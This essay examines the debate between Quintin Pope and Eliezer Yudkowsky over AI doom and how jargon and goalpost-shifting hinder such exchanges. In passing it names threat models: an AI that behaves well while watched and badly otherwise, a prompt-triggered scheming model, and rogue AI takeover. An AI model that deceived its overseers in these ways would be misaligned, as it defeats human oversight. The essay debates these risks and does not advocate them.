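Cowen's radical agnosticism was an objection to fear of AI in general, so he could make it without addressing any particular argument for that fear. Robin Hanson has pointed out that small groups with surprising beliefs often get this kind of response. Insiders develop their own language, and sceptical outsiders usually don't bother to learn it. They then argue that the belief is implausible instead of answering the arguments that convinced the insiders, so each side can complain that the other isn't listening.

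Quintin Pope opens *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) with Hanson's observation and tries to do better. Pope, who later joined Belrose in attacking counting arguments, had watched Yudkowsky tell the Bankless podcast in early 2023 that AI was nearly certain to end humanity. Pope called himself an "alignment insider" and put the chance of doom at about 5%. He had read the Sequences in full, so he knew the rationalist vocabulary. He answered the interview's claims one by one, in order, in more than 9,000 words.

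### Ice cream

Yudkowsky told his hosts that people evolved to want honey, strawberries and freshly killed gazelle, but like ice cream better because it combines more sugar, salt and fat. He used the example to give the same warning about training that Soares gave in 2018.

Pope objected, as Barnett and colleagues also would, that evolution shapes only the genome and not what a person learns. He concluded that an ancient hunter and a modern ice cream eater are separate learners with different experiences. When the modern person eats ice cream, inborn brain circuits deliver a reward that makes them more likely to eat it again. The usual worry about AI is that a single system will behave well while people are watching and badly once they aren't. Two learners raised on different data will usually differ more than one learner does in two settings, so the comparison makes AI look less predictable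 than it is. The only lesson Pope drew from ice cream was that developers shouldn't reward an AI for bad actions, which he admitted is hard because they often don't know the exact shape of the reward functions they use.

A commenter answered that AI developers don't choose each reward either. Once an agent is learning from new experience instead of curated training data, its developers have chosen only the mechanism that assigns rewards, which is all that evolution chose. Someone else suggested that agents needn't learn in the field, because they could log whatever surprised them and developers could retrain them in batches. Pope's argument is therefore strong for a system that stops learning when it is released, but much weaker for one that keeps learning unsupervised.

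Part of this exchange was about the word "training". Pope used it for what happens to a person in one lifetime, while another commenter also used it for natural selection. They agreed about why people like ice cream but disagreed about whether developers have more control over an AI's rewards than evolution had over ours, a question that depends on how companies build their systems.

### "As you run it"

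Yudkowsky's first comment on Pope's post began "This is kinda long". He asked which objection was the strongest, so that he could use it to test whether the post held up. He also wondered why Pope had responded to a simplified, off-the-cuff interview instead of Yudkowsky's more detailed writing.

Pope named his objection about self-improvement, and added that he would most like a reply on evolution. In the interview, Yudkowsky had said that computers quickly overtook the best Go players without an AI that improves itself or even "gets smarter as you run it", as people do over their lives. Pope had called this wrong, because models get smarter throughout training and also get better at learning from new data.

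Yudkowsky replied that Pope had completely misunderstood him. He said he had meant that GPT-4 does not get smarter each time someone runs it in "inference mode", when it produces answers with its weights fixed. His reply, which ended "And that's that, I guess", did not mention evolution.

Pope admitted that this reading had never occurred to him. He added the correction to his post and argued that the claim was still wrong, because developers choose whether a system learns while it runs. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing itself, updated its weights after batches of games. DeepMind could have updated them after each move if it had also trained something to judge individual moves. OpenAI could keep training a model during a conversation, though this would cost more and let hostile users corrupt the model. Researchers had already built systems that learn continuously, and these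 didn't need vastly less data than other systems. Pope therefore did not expect a single fix to make AI systems much more capable.

The new version of the argument is better than the old one, although the systems Pope cited are evidence only of what researchers had managed by 2023. Yudkowsky had some reason to expect less of Pope's other objections once Pope's favourite turned out to rest on a misreading. But Pope misread only one spoken sentence, and the argument about evolution doesn't depend on that misreading.

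### How readers judged the reply

Many readers were angry. One called the first comment "enraging", because insiders often complain that critics don't engage with their ideas and Pope had done so. Another thought it humiliated Pope and that Yudkowsky should have asked him privately. Others preferred that he ask in public, where everyone could see which objection Pope had picked. Someone proposed using a prediction market to decide whether Yudkowsky should read the post, and set one up on Manifold.

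One reader said Yudkowsky's comment had slightly lowered his probability of doom. The reaction makes some sense, because Yudkowsky might have been more willing to give good answers if he had them, but the evidence is weak. A busy man may be curt about a long post whether or not AI is dangerous, so the likelihood ratio is close to one.

Yudkowsky's defenders said that he had already argued at length with Christiano, Ngo and Shah, and that offering to answer one point was better than ignoring the post. One of them said that nobody can respond to every careful critic, and that this is different from refusing to respond to any. The request for the strongest point wasn't a conversation halter, since it asked for more argument, but "That's that" is closer to one.

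In a later comment, Yudkowsky said that anyone who wanted to grapple with his ideas should pick an item from "A List of Lethalities", his written list of reasons to expect disaster. Pope replied that he had already done this. Seven months earlier, he had published a post on item 16, which concerns evolution. It had drawn less than 5% as many comments as his new post, which answered the popular version of Yudkowsky's arguments, got in a day.

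This doesn't fit Hanson's account very well, because Pope knew the insiders' language and used their arguments, but he did not get Yudkowsky's time. Another reader suggested that he hadn't needed it, since a podcast is for the public and a reply to it can be too. On that view, Pope was writing for people who had listened to the interview and remembered Yudkowsky's arguments.

### Would plainer words have helped?

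Yudkowsky's advice for such confusions is to drop the troublesome word and say what one would observe. Following it can mean using jargon, though people often take it as advice to avoid jargon. The sentence that misled Pope used everyday words like "smarter" and "run", and the technical term "inference mode" cleared up the confusion at once. Yudkowsky could also have said that GPT-4's weights are the same after a conversation as before it. That would have been clear because an engineer can check it, though a reader would have needed to know what weights are.

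Yudkowsky told his hosts that the space of possible minds is very wide and that humans occupy one tiny corner of it, differing from one another like cars of the same model painted different colours. Pope called this picture extremely misleading. He argued that the minds people could build soon would cluster together, because the learning methods that work resemble one another and most of the training data is human writing. As evidence, he cited researchers who trained an image classifier with nearly 30 million parameters by adjusting only 40 numbers.

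One commenter was suspicious of the figure of 40, since a few dozen numbers picked at random could hardly hold enough information. After someone found the paper, the commenter saw that the researchers had worked to choose which 40 directions to adjust, so part of the learning had gone into that choice. The result is still interesting, but it is weaker evidence that few kinds of mind are possible.

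Another commenter doubted that Pope and Yudkowsky disagreed about the shape of the space of possible minds. If minds can vary in 40 ways but people differ in only three, then Pope is right that the space is small compared with the millions of numbers in a network, and Yudkowsky is right that people occupy only a small part of it. Pope answered that what a mind learns from matters more than how it is built, so training on human data can bring an AI surprisingly close to human values. That is a claim about AI systems, and a listener could not have learned it from the words "wide" or "compact".

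Readers had even more trouble with a 2008 essay in which Yudkowsky mocked people who built neural networks because brains are also made of connected neurons, calling this "science by voodoo doll". Pope and Alex Turner took the essay as a sign that he had expected neural networks to fail. Others said he had only called the resemblance a bad reason to expect success, and that someone could say this and still expect the networks to work for other reasons. Turner then edited his comment to admit that he had presented an inference as an observation. He later found passages in another essay that made him more confident of his reading.

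Turner was probably right about Yudkowsky's general attitude. But though the "voodoo doll" essay is easy to follow, its readers still disagreed fifteen years later about what it had predicted. It doesn't name a task that neural networks would fail at or a date by which they would have failed. One commenter complained that this vagueness lets Yudkowsky's defenders rescue his forecasts afterwards. By the standard of *Making Beliefs Pay Rent*, the essay should have said what Yudkowsky expected to see.

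### Which danger?

Outsiders also complain that insiders change the subject. In 2023 Blake Richards, Dhanya Sridhar and Guillaume Lajoie, AI researchers affiliated with the institute Mila, co-wrote an op-ed against making extinction from AI a global priority. In an interview that September, they said they preferred the phrase "rogue AI takeover" to "existential risk" because people who used the broader term tended to move the goalposts.

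Sridhar had seen people begin with an AI that has its own goals and then switch to a human organisation using a powerful AI. She called this a motte-and-bailey, which means advancing a bold claim and retreating to a safer one when challenged. Lajoie said that when he told people he didn't worry much about extinction, they brought up other grave harms and wrongly implied that he was denying those too.

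These are recollections, and the people on the other side of the arguments may remember them differently. But the first kind of switch also appears in writing, in the exchange about alien drives, where a defender of Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion went from talking about a strange AI to talking about a selfish superintelligent human.

Changing the subject in a debate can be legitimate. *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* complains about people who doubt every particular story of AI catastrophe, including Yudkowsky's, but still have a "generalized, indefinite worry". It blames blogging, which rewards stories that others can respond to, much as improvised theatre has a rule against saying no. A reader who thought the description might fit them replied that their low probability of catastrophe came from adding up several definite stories: an AI trained towards the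 wrong goal, somebody building a destructive system on purpose, and a scheming model that some prompt sets off.

Suppose this reader gives each of the three stories a 1% chance, for a total of about 3%. If an opponent completely refutes the first, the reader will still be worried and will turn to the second, which the opponent will see as moving the goalposts. The shift is legitimate if the reader admits that the first story failed and lowers the total to about 2%, but if the total stays at 3%, it wasn't based on the stories.

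Richards said he would have supported a statement that extinction from AI is something "researchers need to consider". He objected to calling it a global priority because he thought politicians would remember extinction and forget the faults of current systems, such as bias in mortgage decisions. He and the people who signed the stronger statement may disagree more about what politicians can keep in mind than about the danger, and the phrase "existential risk" doesn't describe that disagreement.

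### Terms and time

Technical fields have good reasons to use their own terms. The difference between "training" and "inference" matters, and explaining it in every conversation would be tiresome. A long explanation also has room for answers that a short one leaves out, so one book can't easily satisfy both readers who want plain words and readers who want every objection answered. *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says the book's underlying arguments already answer everything one critic raised, but concedes that the answers aren't always easy to pick up from the text because the book is short and non-technical.

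This defence works only if the full version exists and people can find it. One commenter noted that the interview transcript doesn't mention "A List of Lethalities", so a listener who had never heard of it would not have learned of it there. Barnett and colleagues said in 2025 that they wanted to engage with their critics but had found "no standard argument to respond to", and they settled on Yudkowsky and Soares's book as the nearest thing to one. An insider who tells critics that they have attacked the wrong version should be able to name the right one, as Yudkowsky did for Pope, and should then expect replies to it.

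Pope, on the other side of the debate, also had trouble answering everyone. Before writing his post, he had been working on another that would explain why every argument for doom he had heard seemed flawed to him. He kept getting discouraged because it would probably have been at least three times as long as the post he published. That post drew so many comments that he later returned to it and promised to spend about the next two weeks on those he hadn't answered.
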